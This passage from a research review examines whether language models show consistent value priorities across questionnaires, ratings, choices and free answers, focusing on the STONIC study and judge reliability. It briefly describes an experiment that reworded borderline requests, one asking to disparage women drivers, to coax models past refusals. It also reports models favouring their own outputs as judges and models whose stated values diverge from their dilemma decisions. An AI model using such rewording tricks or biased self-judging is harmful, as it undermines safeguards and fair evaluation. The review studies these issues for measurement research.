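FULCRA clearly has the best figures of the three scorers, but they cover only the 91 answers for which its scores were available. If those answers were easier to label, the other two scorers would also have done better on them. A fair comparison would test all three on the same 91 answers.

ValueLlama's result is poor even allowing for its different purpose. The annotators' agreement figures are consistent with each of them marking about a third of the values as present. If so, a scorer that marked every value as present in every answer would get an F1 of about .50, well above ValueLlama's .329. ValueLlama's developers designed it to judge both relevance and direction, and this test does not score direction, but ValueLlama must detect a value before it can judge its direction.

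FULCRA has the opposite weakness. It gives an average of 3.5 values per answer a score of .5 or more, and its top two values are usually almost tied (median gap .00024). It may be good at detecting the values in an answer even if it cannot identify the most important one. A value profile ranks values by priority, so the scorer that detects values best may not be the best one for building a profile.

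### Near-identical rankings of models

Chetvergov and colleagues ranked 17 models by how consistent they were across interfaces. The rankings from the other four scorers correlated at .966 to .988 with the ranking from the main scorer, which seems to contradict how much the scorers disagree about individual answers.

The explanation is in the formula:

consistency score = 100 × √(B × V)

B is the share of pairs in which a model chose the response it had rated higher, with ties counting as half. V measures how similar the model's value profiles are across interfaces, with a penalty for missing data. Only V depends on the value labels, so B is the same whichever scorer the researchers use. The amount of missing data is similar across scorers.

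Ordering the 17 models by their published B scores alone, without any value labels, gives a ranking that correlates at .95 with the full one. A scorer that labelled texts almost at random could therefore rank the models in nearly the same order. Chetvergov and colleagues themselves warn that the agreement cannot validate the labels. Even with perfect labels, the ranking would not show whether a model favours security or benevolence, because it orders models by consistency.

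### Would a general-purpose model score better?

Many researchers skip specialised scorers and ask a general-purpose language model to judge the text. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, tested how closely such judges agree. They took 1,946 earnings calls from 2024, in which executives of large American companies answer analysts' questions. Seven inexpensive models from different developers scored each transcript on 13 measures, using the same definitions, scales and instructions.

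The average rank correlation between two models was .52. It was .85 for sentiment but only .32 for integrity, the measure that most resembles a value. Boustanifar and Mansouri divided the variation in scores into three parts. On average, 34% came from differences between transcripts that the models agreed on, 33% from some models generally giving higher scores than others, and 32% from models reacting differently to particular transcripts. For integrity, the differences they agreed on made up 13% of the variation.

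Vague definitions don't explain all of the disagreement between models, because agreement was lowest (.23) on a task with an explicit rule. The task was to count specific words, such as names, dates and sums of money, and divide by the length of the text. Restricting the comparison to scores where both models' stated confidence was high did not raise agreement.

Averaging the scores of several judges makes them more reliable. By the Spearman-Brown formula, seven judges with an average correlation of .52 give a combined score with a reliability of about .88. For a correlation of .32, the figure is .77. In the study, the seven models' average scores ranked transcripts with a reliability of at least .80 on ten of the 13 measures. But averaging reduces only the errors that differ between judges. If all seven tend to rate polite advice as benevolent, their average will have the same bias.

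These figures come from corporate transcripts of nearly 4,000 words, so they do not carry over directly to a short answer about a divorce. Boustanifar and Mansouri also found that newer frontier models disagreed less, though a substantial gap remained. A value profile based on one judge should therefore name the judge and preferably be reported with a second profile from another judge.

### When models write instead of choosing

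Röttger and colleagues found that models answer political questions differently in open-ended and multiple-choice formats. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2026) later compared the values behind short and long answers. They tested five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral, Qwen 2 and OLMo), before and after each was trained to be an assistant.

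For the short answers, each model picked one of two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas. The dataset links every action to a set of values, from a list of 301. Nair and Wang estimated the strength of each value with TrueSkill, a rating system for team games that treats each action as a team of values. For the long answers, the model listed 5, 10 or 20 arguments about the same dilemma, starting with the values it preferred most. GPT-4o then labelled the values in each argument, and the score for a value was

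preference = −average of (position of the first argument with that value / number of arguments)

If privacy first appears in argument 2 of 10 in one answer and in argument 6 of 10 in another, its score is −(.2 + .6)/2, or −.4. A value that tends to come up earlier scores closer to zero, which counts as a stronger preference.

With ten arguments, the correlations between short and long answers were at most about .2. Assistant training raised them modestly overall. The correlations were even lower in limited tests with larger Llama 3 and Qwen 2 models (70 and 72 billion parameters).

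Noise explains part of the low correlation between long answers and choices. When Nair and Wang sampled ten long answers to the same prompts at a temperature of .9, the value orders had an average correlation of only about .4 for the most consistent models. If the long answers have a reliability of .40 and the choices have a reliability of, say, .90, the highest correlation that could be observed between them is .60. An observed correlation of .20 would then correspond to a true correlation of about .33, which is still far from a single shared profile.

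The measure used for the long answers may also lower the correlation. A model might put an argument first because it is easy to explain, or list all the arguments for an action before those against it. A value's position would then depend on the layout of the answer. With 301 labels, including near-synonyms such as respect for boundaries and respect for personal space, small differences in labelling can also change the order. GPT-4o's labels matched human labels fairly well, with an F1 of .82, but all 200 arguments in that check came from one model, Llama 3 8B.

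Comparing long answers of different lengths is better controlled, because the task and the scorer stay the same. On the everyday dilemmas, the profiles from 10 and 20 arguments were fairly similar, but those from 5 arguments matched the others less well. On 63 questions about public issues such as crime and automation, agreement was generally lower, and assistant training did not reliably improve it. Asking for a longer list can therefore change which values seem to come first.

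### A correlation of .874

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports much closer agreement between a model's ratings and a judge's reading of its text. Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each rated the 40 portraits of the PVQ, and GPT-4o judged how much each model's text resembled that of someone who held a given value. The average correlation between the two sets of ratings was .874, and no model's correlation was below .80.

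The correlation between the model's ratings and GPT-4o's shows mainly that GPT-4o can recover a rating from the reasons given for it, because both sets of ratings concern the questionnaire. The prompt asked the model for a score from 1 to 6 and for one or two sentences explaining which of its training rules made it agree or disagree with the portrait. Zhang and colleagues do not report removing the score before GPT-4o judged the reply, and if it was still there, GPT-4o could have copied it. Even without the score, the explanation was written to justify it. The correlation would be strong evidence for a single profile if GPT-4o had instead rated free advice about dilemmas.

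Shared rating habits could also raise the correlation. If every model gave benevolence portraits a 6 and power portraits a 1, and GPT-4o tended to rate any assistant as benevolent and uninterested in power, the ratings would correlate strongly for every model. This could happen even if GPT-4o's ratings barely depended on the text. The prompt made similar ratings more likely because it instructed models to compare each portrait with guidelines such as helpfulness, safety and neutrality. Contreras's finding that self-reports can match model judges better than they match people is another reason for caution.

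A simple test would compare one model's ratings with GPT-4o's judgements of a different model's replies. A correlation still near .87 would reflect what assistants have in common. If the correlation fell sharply, GPT-4o must have detected something specific to each model, although it might have done so by reading the score.

Zhang and colleagues have better evidence that GPT-4o can judge text. Three data science students and another model, Qwen3.6-plus, rated 150 responses from six of the models. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the students' at .748 on average, almost as high as the students' correlation with one another (.760). Each correlation was calculated within a single value, so the raters could not have produced it just by all rating benevolence above power. GPT-4o's ratings correlated slightly more with Qwen3.6-plus's (.804), which may mean that the two models share some rating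 habits or only that their ratings contain less noise than the students'.

When the same judge scored what the models wrote about concrete dilemmas, the models' value profiles no longer matched their answers to the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). Each dilemma set two values against each other, such as power against universalism in a dispute over a dam, and the models had to say what the people involved should do and why. Benevolence and tradition ranked higher than on the PVQ in all ten models. Conformity and power ranked lower in nine models, and universalism ranked lower in eight.

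The judge was the same, so a change of scorer cannot explain the shift, but the choice of dilemmas might. Conformity fell by an average of .99 points while tradition rose by .78, although each was set against the same three values (self-direction, stimulation and hedonism). Conformity and tradition each appeared in only nine basic scenarios, so a few in which tradition happened to be the sensible option could explain much of the difference. Still, most models shifted in the same direction, as the constructed-preference account predicts for a change of task.

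The written answers also depended heavily on the role in the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues told a model to answer as someone who favoured one side of the dilemma, its answers scored on average 2.46 points higher on that side's value than when it answered as someone who favoured the other side. This is nearly half the range of the six-point scale. Accurate scores of such text therefore measure the role's values, which may not be the model's own.

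### Predicting behaviour from text

A value ranking is more convincing if it predicts what a model does in new situations. Tim, a researcher who gives only his first name, tested this in an interim note on the Alignment Forum, using data from *Stress Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025). The dataset has 43,960 user questions, each involving two values, and an automated grader scored how strongly each model's answer expressed both. The 3,302 values, which include copyright respect and dramatic craft, are much more specific than Schwartz's ten.

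Tim treated every question as a contest between its two values and fitted a Bradley-Terry model for each language model to rank the values, correcting for questions that nudged the answer towards one value. He then fitted the rankings on 90% of the data and predicted the winners in the other 10%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The predictions were right 88.1% of the time for Grok-4, 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 63.9% for GPT-4o and 62.4% for o4-mini.

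A low figure may mean that the model's preferences are weak or depend on the situation, or that the grader's scores are noisy. The high figures show that some models' written answers follow a fairly stable order of values. But the test questions came from the same dataset and the same grader scored the answers, so any consistent bias in the grader would make the scores easier to predict.

In the second test, an automated auditor held longer conversations with four models whose rankings had predicted well, or at least better than most, and a grader again scored the values they expressed. The rankings predicted which value in a pair would score higher more often than chance, though less well for GPT-4.1-mini. The test used only 20 pairs of values, and Tim had chosen ones on which the models seemed to have strong preferences and to differ from one another.

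GPT-4.1-mini's weaker result may come from smaller gaps between its values. Its strengths for dramatic craft and narrative restraint differed by 1.73, which implies that dramatic craft should win about 85% of the time. Grok-4's gap was 7.10, which implies a win rate above 99.9%. The rankings also predicted which of two models would favour a value more, but only for some pairs of models, so the evidence that each model has its own value profile is mixed.

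The rankings did not help predict refusals. Tim wrote ten borderline requests that models might refuse and reworded them to appeal to values that each model ranked highly. One request asked for reasons why women are terrible drivers, and the reworded version mentioned the user's calculus exam because Grok-4 ranked academic excellence highly. Overall, the rewording did not make models more likely to comply. The one exception was Grok-4 on an additional set of requests written by Claude (p = .02), but with so many comparisons, that result could easily be due to chance.

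Tim suggests that training may give models firm rules about refusals that override their other values. The rewording may also have been too superficial to activate those values, since an exam result is no real reason to disparage women drivers.

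## The same situations put as ratings, choices and free-answer prompts

Chetvergov and colleagues designed STONIC to vary the answer format while keeping the subject fixed, whereas comparing a questionnaire with written advice changes both. Each model rated prewritten responses to a situation, chose between the same responses, and wrote its own answer without seeing them.

### The design

The situations come from four existing datasets, or banks.

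| Bank | Situations | Responses to each | Rating prompts | Choice prompts | Free-answer prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Portrait | 104 | 5 | 520 | 2,080 | 104 |
| AIRiskDilemmas | 3,000 | 2 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| DailyDilemmas | 1,360 | 2 | 2,720 | 2,720 | 1,360 |
| MoralChoice | 680 | 2 | 1,360 | 1,360 | 680 |
| Total | 5,144 | | 10,600 | 12,160 | 5,144 |

Each of the 104 Value Portrait situations has five prewritten responses, which make ten pairs. Showing each pair in both orders gives 2,080 choice prompts. With the 40-item PVQ added, each configuration received 27,944 prompts, and all 35 configurations together received 978,040. In a later task, the models chose between their own free answers and the prewritten responses.

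Value Portrait is the set of chatbot, Reddit and advice-column situations from Han and colleagues. AIRiskDilemmas, from *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025), contains conflicts about the development and use of AI. *DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) contains generated moral dilemmas about relationships, work and other everyday matters. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced MoralChoice, which has two groups of situations. In the first group, neither action is clearly better. For example, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help to end her life, and the model chooses whether to help or refuse. The other 687 situations have an obvious answer, such as stopping for a pedestrian. STONIC leaves these out, and they would show little about values because nearly every model would choose the same action.

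A configuration is a model version with its prompt format and settings. Twenty of the 35 configurations use instruction-tuned models, and the other 15 use base models, which have not had that training. Chetvergov and colleagues ran each prompt once at temperature zero. They accepted a rating only if it was one of six set phrases with no other text, and a choice only if it was one of two set answers.

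The questions in the three prompts differ slightly. Ratings are about similarity to the model's own thoughts, choices are about what it "would do or endorse", and free answers are about what should be done and why.

Some of the disagreement between STONIC's formats could come from what the prompts ask rather than how the model has to answer. *GYROval* gives some idea of how large this effect could be. It tests 20 models on 224 scenarios, each offering a choice between a more traditional or obedient option and a more secular or independent one. The models picked the secular or independent option 57.3% of the time when they acted for a user and 79.7% of the time when they judged someone else's behaviour. The two roles used different scenarios on the same topics and values, which may explain part of the gap.

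### Do ratings predict choices?

For each pair of responses, Chetvergov and colleagues checked whether the model chose the one it had rated higher. A pair scores 1 if the model chose the higher-rated response, 0 if it chose the lower-rated one, and 0.5 if the ratings were equal. The effect is the average score minus 0.5, so 0 means chance-level agreement and +0.5 means perfect agreement. Here is an invented example with four pairs.

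| Rating of first response | Rating of second response | Choice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | First | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | First | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | Second | 0.5 |
| 2 | 5 | First | 0 |

The average score is .625, so the effect is +.125. STONIC averages the scores within each bank, then weights the four banks equally. Otherwise AIRiskDilemmas would count almost 30 times as much as Value Portrait.

Seventeen configurations gave enough usable answers to calculate the effect, and it was positive for all of them in every bank. It ranged from +.084 for the base version of Granite 3.3 8B to +.357 for Qwen3.6 27B, with a median of +.197. Ten of the 17, all instruction-tuned, met all the conditions that Chetvergov and colleagues had set in advance for calling an effect supported, and the median for those ten was +.228.

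To count as supported, a configuration needs usable answers to at least 80% of the items and for at least 80 situations in every bank. The effect must also be positive overall and in at least three banks, and leaving out any one bank must not turn it negative. It must also remain significant after a Holm correction. Without a correction, 35 tests at the .05 level would produce nearly two false positives on average if no effect existed. The Holm method multiplies the smallest p-value by 35, the next smallest by 34, and so on.

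All 17 configurations had a corrected p-value of .0017 and a positive effect in every bank, so the seven that didn't pass must have had too few usable answers. The count of ten therefore partly reflects how many configurations followed the format, and it doesn't mean that ratings failed to predict choices in the other seven.

Chetvergov and colleagues treat missing answers as missing data rather than as an effect of zero. Ministral 3 14B, for example, rated every response in the required format but never gave a usable choice. An effect of zero would mean that its ratings failed to predict its choices, but it had no usable choices to predict. Eighteen configurations have no result for similar reasons, and 14 of them are base models, so it is impossible to tell whether instruction tuning made ratings and choices agree.

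Leaving unusable answers blank does not remove all the bias. If a model mostly breaks the required format on hard dilemmas, the remaining choices will be easier, and its ratings will seem to predict its choices better than they do. This could have happened with GLM-4.7-Flash, which gave usable answers to only about half of its choice prompts.

The size of the effect is also hard to interpret, because STONIC does not report how often the two ratings were equal. An effect of +.228 means an average score of .728. With no equal ratings, a model would have chosen the higher-rated response in about 73% of pairs. With equal ratings in 40% of pairs, it would have chosen the higher-rated response in 88% of the rest:

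.4 × .5 + .6 × .88 = .728

Equal ratings may also explain why the median effect was only +.120 in Value Portrait, compared with +.222 to +.237 in the other banks. Value Portrait offers five pieces of advice for each situation, and a model may give several of them the same rating. The other banks offer two competing actions for each.

These results are good evidence that the models have preferences on most of these items. If the layout of the question determined the answers, ratings of single responses would not predict later choices in all four banks. But most models may share these preferences. Scherrer and colleagues found especially strong agreement among GPT-4, two early Claude models and Google's PaLM 2, even in situations where neither action was clearly better.

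### How often option order changed the choice

Every pair appears in both orders, so a model that responds only to content will pick option A in exactly half of its choices. All eighteen configurations with enough data for this test differed significantly from half, ten towards A and eight towards B. Ministral 8B picked A in 65.7% of its choices, and Llama 3 8B in 38.6%.

The median departure was only +.022, but biases towards A and B cancel out in this figure. The median size of the bias, regardless of direction, was about .075. Bias differed even within a model family. Among the Qwen2.5 base models, the 7B leaned towards A and the 14B towards B, so researchers cannot use one model's bias to correct another's.

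These figures also give a minimum for how often swapping the options changed a model's choice. A stable pair contributes one A and one B, a reversal towards A contributes two As, and a reversal towards B contributes none. If both orders produced usable answers,

reversals towards A − reversals towards B = 2 × (share of A answers − .5)

where both kinds of reversal are shares of all pairs. The difference is .31 for Ministral 8B, so at least 31% of its pairs reversed. A bias of .075 implies that at least 15% did. The true figures could be much higher, because reversals in opposite directions cancel out here too. AVIBE, whose bias was only +.018, could have reversed on 4% of its pairs or on 40%.

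Many of these reversals may come from weak preferences. Scherrer and colleagues gave 28 models each MoralChoice situation in six versions (three phrasings, each in two orders) and sampled several answers to each version. Most of the models were uncertain about the ambiguous situations. The models tested in STONIC could not express this uncertainty because they had to choose one of two responses and answered only once in each order.

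The two-option format may also change which values a model seems to favour. Mahajan and colleagues cite a study by Liu and colleagues in which models moved from protective to personal values when they no longer had to choose between two options. The format could also explain some of the difference between STONIC's choices and free answers.

### Agreement between value profiles

A model can choose the responses it rated highest and still express different values when it writes. To check for this, Chetvergov and colleagues used their main scorer to build a value profile of each model from each format, then compared the order of the ten values across that model's profiles.

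| Profiles compared | Configurations | Median rank correlation | Range | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 17 | .733 | −.38 to .95 | 14 |
| Choices and free answers | 23 | .503 | .13 to .70 | 23 |
| Ratings and free answers | 18 | .436 | −.48 to .66 | 14 |
| PVQ and free answers | 14 | .037 | −.18 to .46 | 8 |

Ratings and choices have the highest correlation, but this is weak evidence of shared values because both profiles use the value scores of the same prewritten responses. Suppose a model rates two responses 5 and 3. Each rating is one point from their average, so the rating profile for that situation is the first response's value scores minus the second's. The choice profile is identical if the model chooses the first response and the exact opposite if it chooses the second. With two responses, the profiles can therefore only point in the same direction or in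 opposite directions, regardless of the responses' value scores.

Much of this agreement survives when the researchers add up many situations. Take a model that gives equal ratings in 40% of pairs, and ratings one point apart in the rest, where it chooses the higher-rated response 88% of the time. If its choices are all stable and the scorer assigns values at random, the expected correlation between its two profiles is about

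.6 × (.88 − .12) / √.6 = .59

With only ten values, a single model's correlation can be far from the median of .733, and three configurations had negative correlations. Much of that median could also just reflect the earlier finding that ratings predict choices.

The free-answer profile does not use the scores of the prewritten responses. Its correlations are therefore more informative, but they may still reflect an order of values that most models share. The table shows the average order in each format, where 1 is the highest rank. The averages cover 14 configurations for the PVQ, 18 for ratings, 23 for choices and 34 for free answers.

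| Value | PVQ | Ratings | Choices | Free answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Stimulation | 6 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Hedonism | 4 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Achievement | 7 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Power | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Security | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Conformity | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Tradition | 8 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Benevolence | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Universalism | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 |

Averaged over models, the order of values in free answers correlates at .58 with the order in choices and at .55 with the order in ratings. Both correlations are slightly higher than the median correlation within a single model, so an order of values that the models share could produce all of the agreement. The correlations are therefore no evidence that each model has its own profile, but they don't rule it out, because averaging over models also removes noise.

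The individual choice profiles resemble one another, as do the free-answer profiles. Self-direction is among the top two values in 20 of the 23 choice profiles but in only two of the 34 free-answer profiles. In the other 32, the top two both come from security, achievement, benevolence and conformity. Self-direction therefore drops in nearly all models when they write instead of choosing, and the constructed-preference account predicts this kind of common shift.

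The prewritten responses could also have caused it. If the more sensible response usually favours self-direction, models will score high on self-direction when they choose, whatever they would write themselves. In 19 of the 23 choice profiles, the top two values are self-direction and conformity, which lie almost opposite each other on Schwartz's circle and should usually conflict. The selection of responses or the value labels may explain this better than the models' priorities do.

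The choice of situations clearly affects the free-answer profiles. Benevolence ranks first in Value Portrait, conformity in DailyDilemmas, and security in AIRiskDilemmas and MoralChoice. Instruction tuning seems to make little difference. Chetvergov and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions in 13 model families, and the median difference was no more than about .025 for any value, while average scores in the free answers ranged from 0 to about .15. Either this training does little to change the values a model expresses in writing, or the profile depends mostly on the situations and the scorer.

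### Why the questionnaire disagrees with the free answers

*GYROval* cites the .037 correlation between the PVQ and free answers as a reason to use only one format. Using a single format avoids the mismatch but cannot show whether the results would hold in another. It is also doubtful that the change of format caused the low correlation. The PVQ and the situation ratings both ask how similar something is to the respondent, yet their average value rankings correlate at only .10. Conformity is ninth on the PVQ and first in the situation ratings. The PVQ ranking correlates more strongly with the ranking from the choices (.42), even though the two formats differ.

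The PVQ also differs from the other tasks in subject and scoring. Its items describe people in general terms, and its scores come directly from the ratings, without a separate scorer. The scorer could matter a lot for universalism, which ranks second on the PVQ but ninth in the free answers, where the main scorer rarely detects it. Leaving out universalism raises the correlation between the average PVQ and free-answer rankings from .15 to .37.

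Zhang and colleagues used the same judge for the PVQ and for written answers to dilemmas, and their ten models' value priorities still shifted broadly between the two. The scorer is therefore probably not the whole explanation, and the change from general descriptions to specific dilemmas may matter too.

### Comparing values within the same situation

STONIC also tests whether ratings, choices and free answers express similar values in response to the same situation. The test measures the cosine similarity between two sets of value scores and compares real matches with randomly shuffled ones:

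effect = average similarity for the same situation − average similarity for randomly paired situations from the same bank

The effect is how much more similar a model's profiles from two formats are, on average, when they come from the same situation than when they come from different situations. For ratings and free answers, the median effect was +.070. The effect was positive in all 18 configurations with enough data, and the confidence interval excluded zero in 14. The median was +.074 for choices and free answers. It was +.665 for ratings and choices, but that comparison again uses scores of the same responses for both formats.

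A scorer that finds benevolence in almost any text raises both averages, so subtracting the shuffled baseline removes its influence. But the subtraction also removes any preference that a model has in every situation. If a model favours benevolence over power to the same degree in all situations and all three formats, its answers are exactly what a single stable profile would produce. Its effect would still be zero, because its profiles would match perfectly both before and after shuffling.

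A positive effect shows that the values a model expresses change with the situation in similar ways in both formats. For example, in a dangerous situation, security might come up both in the response a model rates highly and in the advice it writes. That could happen because the situation is about danger, even if the model has no stable priorities. The +.070 is therefore evidence that the situation has a similar effect in both formats, but it doesn't measure whether the model has the same values in both.

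### A coverage rule that no model could meet

No configuration met this test's reporting conditions, which required usable value profiles for at least 80% of the situations in every bank. The main scorer detected no value in 46.9% of the free answers, and Chetvergov and colleagues counted those answers as missing.

The base version of GigaChat 3.1 had the highest share of free answers with usable profiles, at 78.4%. An overall share below 80% means that at least one bank is below 80%, so every configuration was certain to fail the two comparisons that involve free answers, however closely its values agreed. The comparison between ratings and choices failed the coverage rule too. It also loses situations when ratings are equal or choices change with option order, because neither produces a usable profile.

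These free answers would probably have passed if FULCRA or the DeBERTa classifier had scored them, because both give nearly every free answer a profile, but the labels could still have been wrong.

STONIC failed to confirm a shared profile, but Chetvergov and colleagues say that coverage limited the result and that it is not evidence of a zero effect. Even with full coverage, the test would have missed a profile that stays the same in every situation.

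### Single answers and missing frontier models

Each prompt produced only one answer, but repeating the prompts at temperature zero would probably have added little. *GYROval* ran every scenario 30 or 50 times at temperature zero on 20 models, including closed ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The median model gave the same answer about 99.5% of the time, and the least consistent 91.7%. *GYROval* also describes an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which swapping the options gave slightly better results than repeated sampling at the same cost. It was therefore sensible for STONIC to use its second choice prompt to reverse the order of the options.

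Temperature zero can still distort a profile, because a slight preference that recurs in every situation looks the same as a strong one. The prompt wording may also introduce bias, and three of STONIC's four banks use the same basic wording for every situation. Averaging over thousands of situations removes much of the random error in single answers, but it doesn't remove bias from the wording or the scorer, because that bias recurs in every situation.

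STONIC is also limited because it has no closed frontier models and all four banks are in English. According to *GYROval*, STONIC leaves out closed models because part of the study examines internal activations, which requires access to a model's parameters.

*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* tested two closed models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the AIRiskDilemmas bank. It compared the priorities each model stated when choosing between named values with those implied by its decisions in the dilemmas. The rank correlations were −.115 for GPT-4o and −.318 for Claude. Both models ranked privacy 14th of 16 when asked directly, but first in their decisions. With 16 values, correlations this size are compatible with no relationship. Both measurements used choices, so they can't show whether ratings or free answers would give the same priorities. Both models are also much older than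 the frontier systems of late 2026.

The STONIC results don't show clearly whether newer models are more consistent. Qwen3.6 27B and Qwen3.6 35B-A3B had the strongest link between ratings and choices, with effects of +.357 and +.341, and the next highest effect was +.261. But Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a model of similar size, reached only +.201, and GLM-4.7-Flash reached +.185. The high figures may be specific to the Qwen3.6 family.

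## What carries over from a model's writing to its later choices

In STONIC's last task, Chetvergov and colleagues had each model choose between its own free answer and each prewritten response to the same situation, showing every pair in both orders. They reused the prompt from the earlier choices, which did not indicate that the model had written one of the two texts. They scored a pair +1 if the model chose its own answer in both orders, −1 if it chose the prewritten response in both, and 0 if its choice changed with the order.

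Seventeen configurations gave enough usable answers in every bank, and all 17 preferred their own answers. Their average scores ranged from .508 for the base version of Qwen2.5 7B to .932 for AVIBE, with a median of .790. GLM-4.7-Flash, the model from the divorce example, has no result because too few of its answers were usable.

Since reversals count as 0, different mixtures of choices can produce the same score:

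| Own answer chosen in both orders | Prewritten response chosen in both orders | Choice changed with the order | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89.5% | 10.5% | 0% | .790 |
| 84.5% | 5.5% | 10% | .790 |
| 79.0% | 0% | 21% | .790 |

A score of .790 therefore means that the model made a stable choice of its own answer in 79% to 89.5% of pairs. Its share of individual choices is the same in every row, because a reversal gives one win to each text:

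share of choices won by the own answer = (1 + score) / 2 = 89.5%

The lowest and highest scores correspond to 75.4% and 96.6%. By comparison, the median score for choosing the higher-rated response was about 73% in the ten configurations where that effect was supported. But that test used only prewritten responses, while a model's own answer differs from the alternatives in many ways besides the values it expresses.

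### Why the recommended action is not enough

In three of the four banks, the two prewritten responses are competing actions, such as helping a terminally ill mother to die or refusing. A model that writes in favour of refusing should prefer its own answer to the response that helps her. But when its answer is compared with the prewritten refusal, both texts recommend refusing. If only the action mattered, the model would have no reason to favour either text, so the expected score for that pair would be 0 and the average for the situation could be at most .5.

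The median model scored well above that. Even with a perfect score of 1 on Value Portrait, the fourth bank, its average on the other three banks would have to be

(4 × .790 − 1) / 3 = .72

Even if the model always preferred its own answer to one recommending the opposite action, it would have to score at least 2 × .72 − 1, or .44, against the response that recommended the same action. So something besides the choice between the two actions probably helped its own text win.

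One possibility is that the model often recommended a third course, such as a compromise, and preferred it to both actions. Its answer also included reasons, as the prompt required, while the MoralChoice responses are short descriptions of actions. The model may therefore have favoured its answer because it was longer, more complete or more detailed about the situation. It may also have agreed with the reasons, in which case its values would have influenced the choice.

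Familiarity is a particularly plausible explanation in STONIC. The models wrote their answers at temperature zero, so each answer has low perplexity for the model that wrote it. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) cites a finding by Wataoka and colleagues that models acting as judges gave higher scores to low-perplexity text, whoever had written it. Familiarity would also explain why the three base models among the 17, which had no assistant training, preferred their own answers. They scored .508, .574 and .720, compared with .805, .766 and .822 for their instruction-tuned versions.

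But familiarity may not fully explain self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured it with a ratio that is above 1 when judges favour their own outputs. Among the outputs with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was still 1.48 on a coding benchmark, but only 1.03 on a health benchmark. Self-preference also grew with output length on both benchmarks, and it was stronger when a judge recognised its own output.

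The evidence on whether models recognise their own writing is mixed. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) describes work by Panickssery and colleagues in which models recognised and favoured their own outputs, and fine-tuning strengthened both tendencies. Żatuchin cites two later studies that found no consistent self-recognition.

### Would another model's answer do as well?

The most informative missing control is another model's free answer. Suppose that models X and Y each choose between free answers and the prewritten responses, with these invented results:

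| Free answer written by | Share of X's choices it wins | Share of Y's choices it wins |
|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 88% |
| Y | 87% | 89% |

Both models choose their own answers about 90% of the time, but they choose each other's almost as often. The own-model premium is the average rate at which they choose their own answers minus the average rate at which they choose the other model's, or 89.5 − 87.5 = 2 percentage points. If X writes better than Y, both averages rise equally and the premium stays the same. STONIC's models all responded to the same situations, so researchers could run this test on the existing free answers.

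Żatuchin did this with data from Laurito and colleagues, who had five models write descriptions of products, papers and films, then choose between model-written and human-written descriptions. For products, the models chose the model-written text 78.8% of the time when it was their own and 77.5% when it came from another of the five. Across all three types of item, they chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than another model's, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones in 77% to 95% of cases, whereas people did so in 36%.

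This suggests most of the 89.5% in STONIC could come from a preference that models share. However, the five models date from 2024 or earlier, and product descriptions contain no moral advice. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so he has a commercial interest in the question, though his analysis uses public data.

A general preference for model-written text cannot explain STONIC's result either, because language models also wrote many of the prewritten responses, including those in Value Portrait.

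Żatuchin applied the same test to four models studied by Tan and colleagues and found a much larger premium of 14.8 points. Those models answered factual questions using two passages, one retrieved from a collection and one written by a model. A model's own passage repeated the answer it would already have given, so the model may have favoured the passage for its content. STONIC's free answers are more like these passages than like product descriptions, because each contains a recommendation the model has already made. But the 14.8-point premium was only just significant (p = .042), and the models favoured text from closely related models almost as much as their own.

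*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which studies answers to medical questions, controls for answer quality differently. It compares how a model ranks its own answer with how outside models rank the same answer. Every model ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside models did, and hiding the models' names reduced this bias by only about 8%. The remaining bias may come from a model favouring its own style or certain kinds of evidence. Favouring certain kinds of evidence would be closer to a value.

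### Separating the wording from the advice

A premium for the model's own answer would still not show whether the model prefers its wording or its advice. Several controls could help to separate them:

| Text compared with the model's own answer | What stays the same | What a remaining preference could reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Another model's answer with the same recommendation | The action | Wording, detail or reasons |
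| A paraphrase of the own answer by another model | The action and the reasons | Wording or familiarity |
| Another model's answer with the opposite recommendation, matched for length and quality | Length and quality | The advice, or the model's own style |
| The model's own best case for the opposite action | The writer and, roughly, the style | The advice, or a weaker argument for the other side |

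The last control comes closest to testing values, provided the two arguments are equally good. A model may write a weaker case for an action it would not recommend, so people or other models should compare the quality of both texts. But their own values will influence that comparison. Someone who cares most about security, for example, may think cautious advice is better written.

Studies of judges show how much such controls can matter. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) corrected for judges' unreliable votes on difficult questions. On a set of mathematics problems, the correction reduced measured self-preference from 29.4% to 4.4% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 46.6% to 18.9% for Qwen2.5 7B. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared judges' scores for their own answers with independent "gold" judgements of the same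 answers. Żatuchin reports that rewriting both answers in one style reduced measured self-preference by a third to a half, so wording accounts for a good part of it but perhaps not all.

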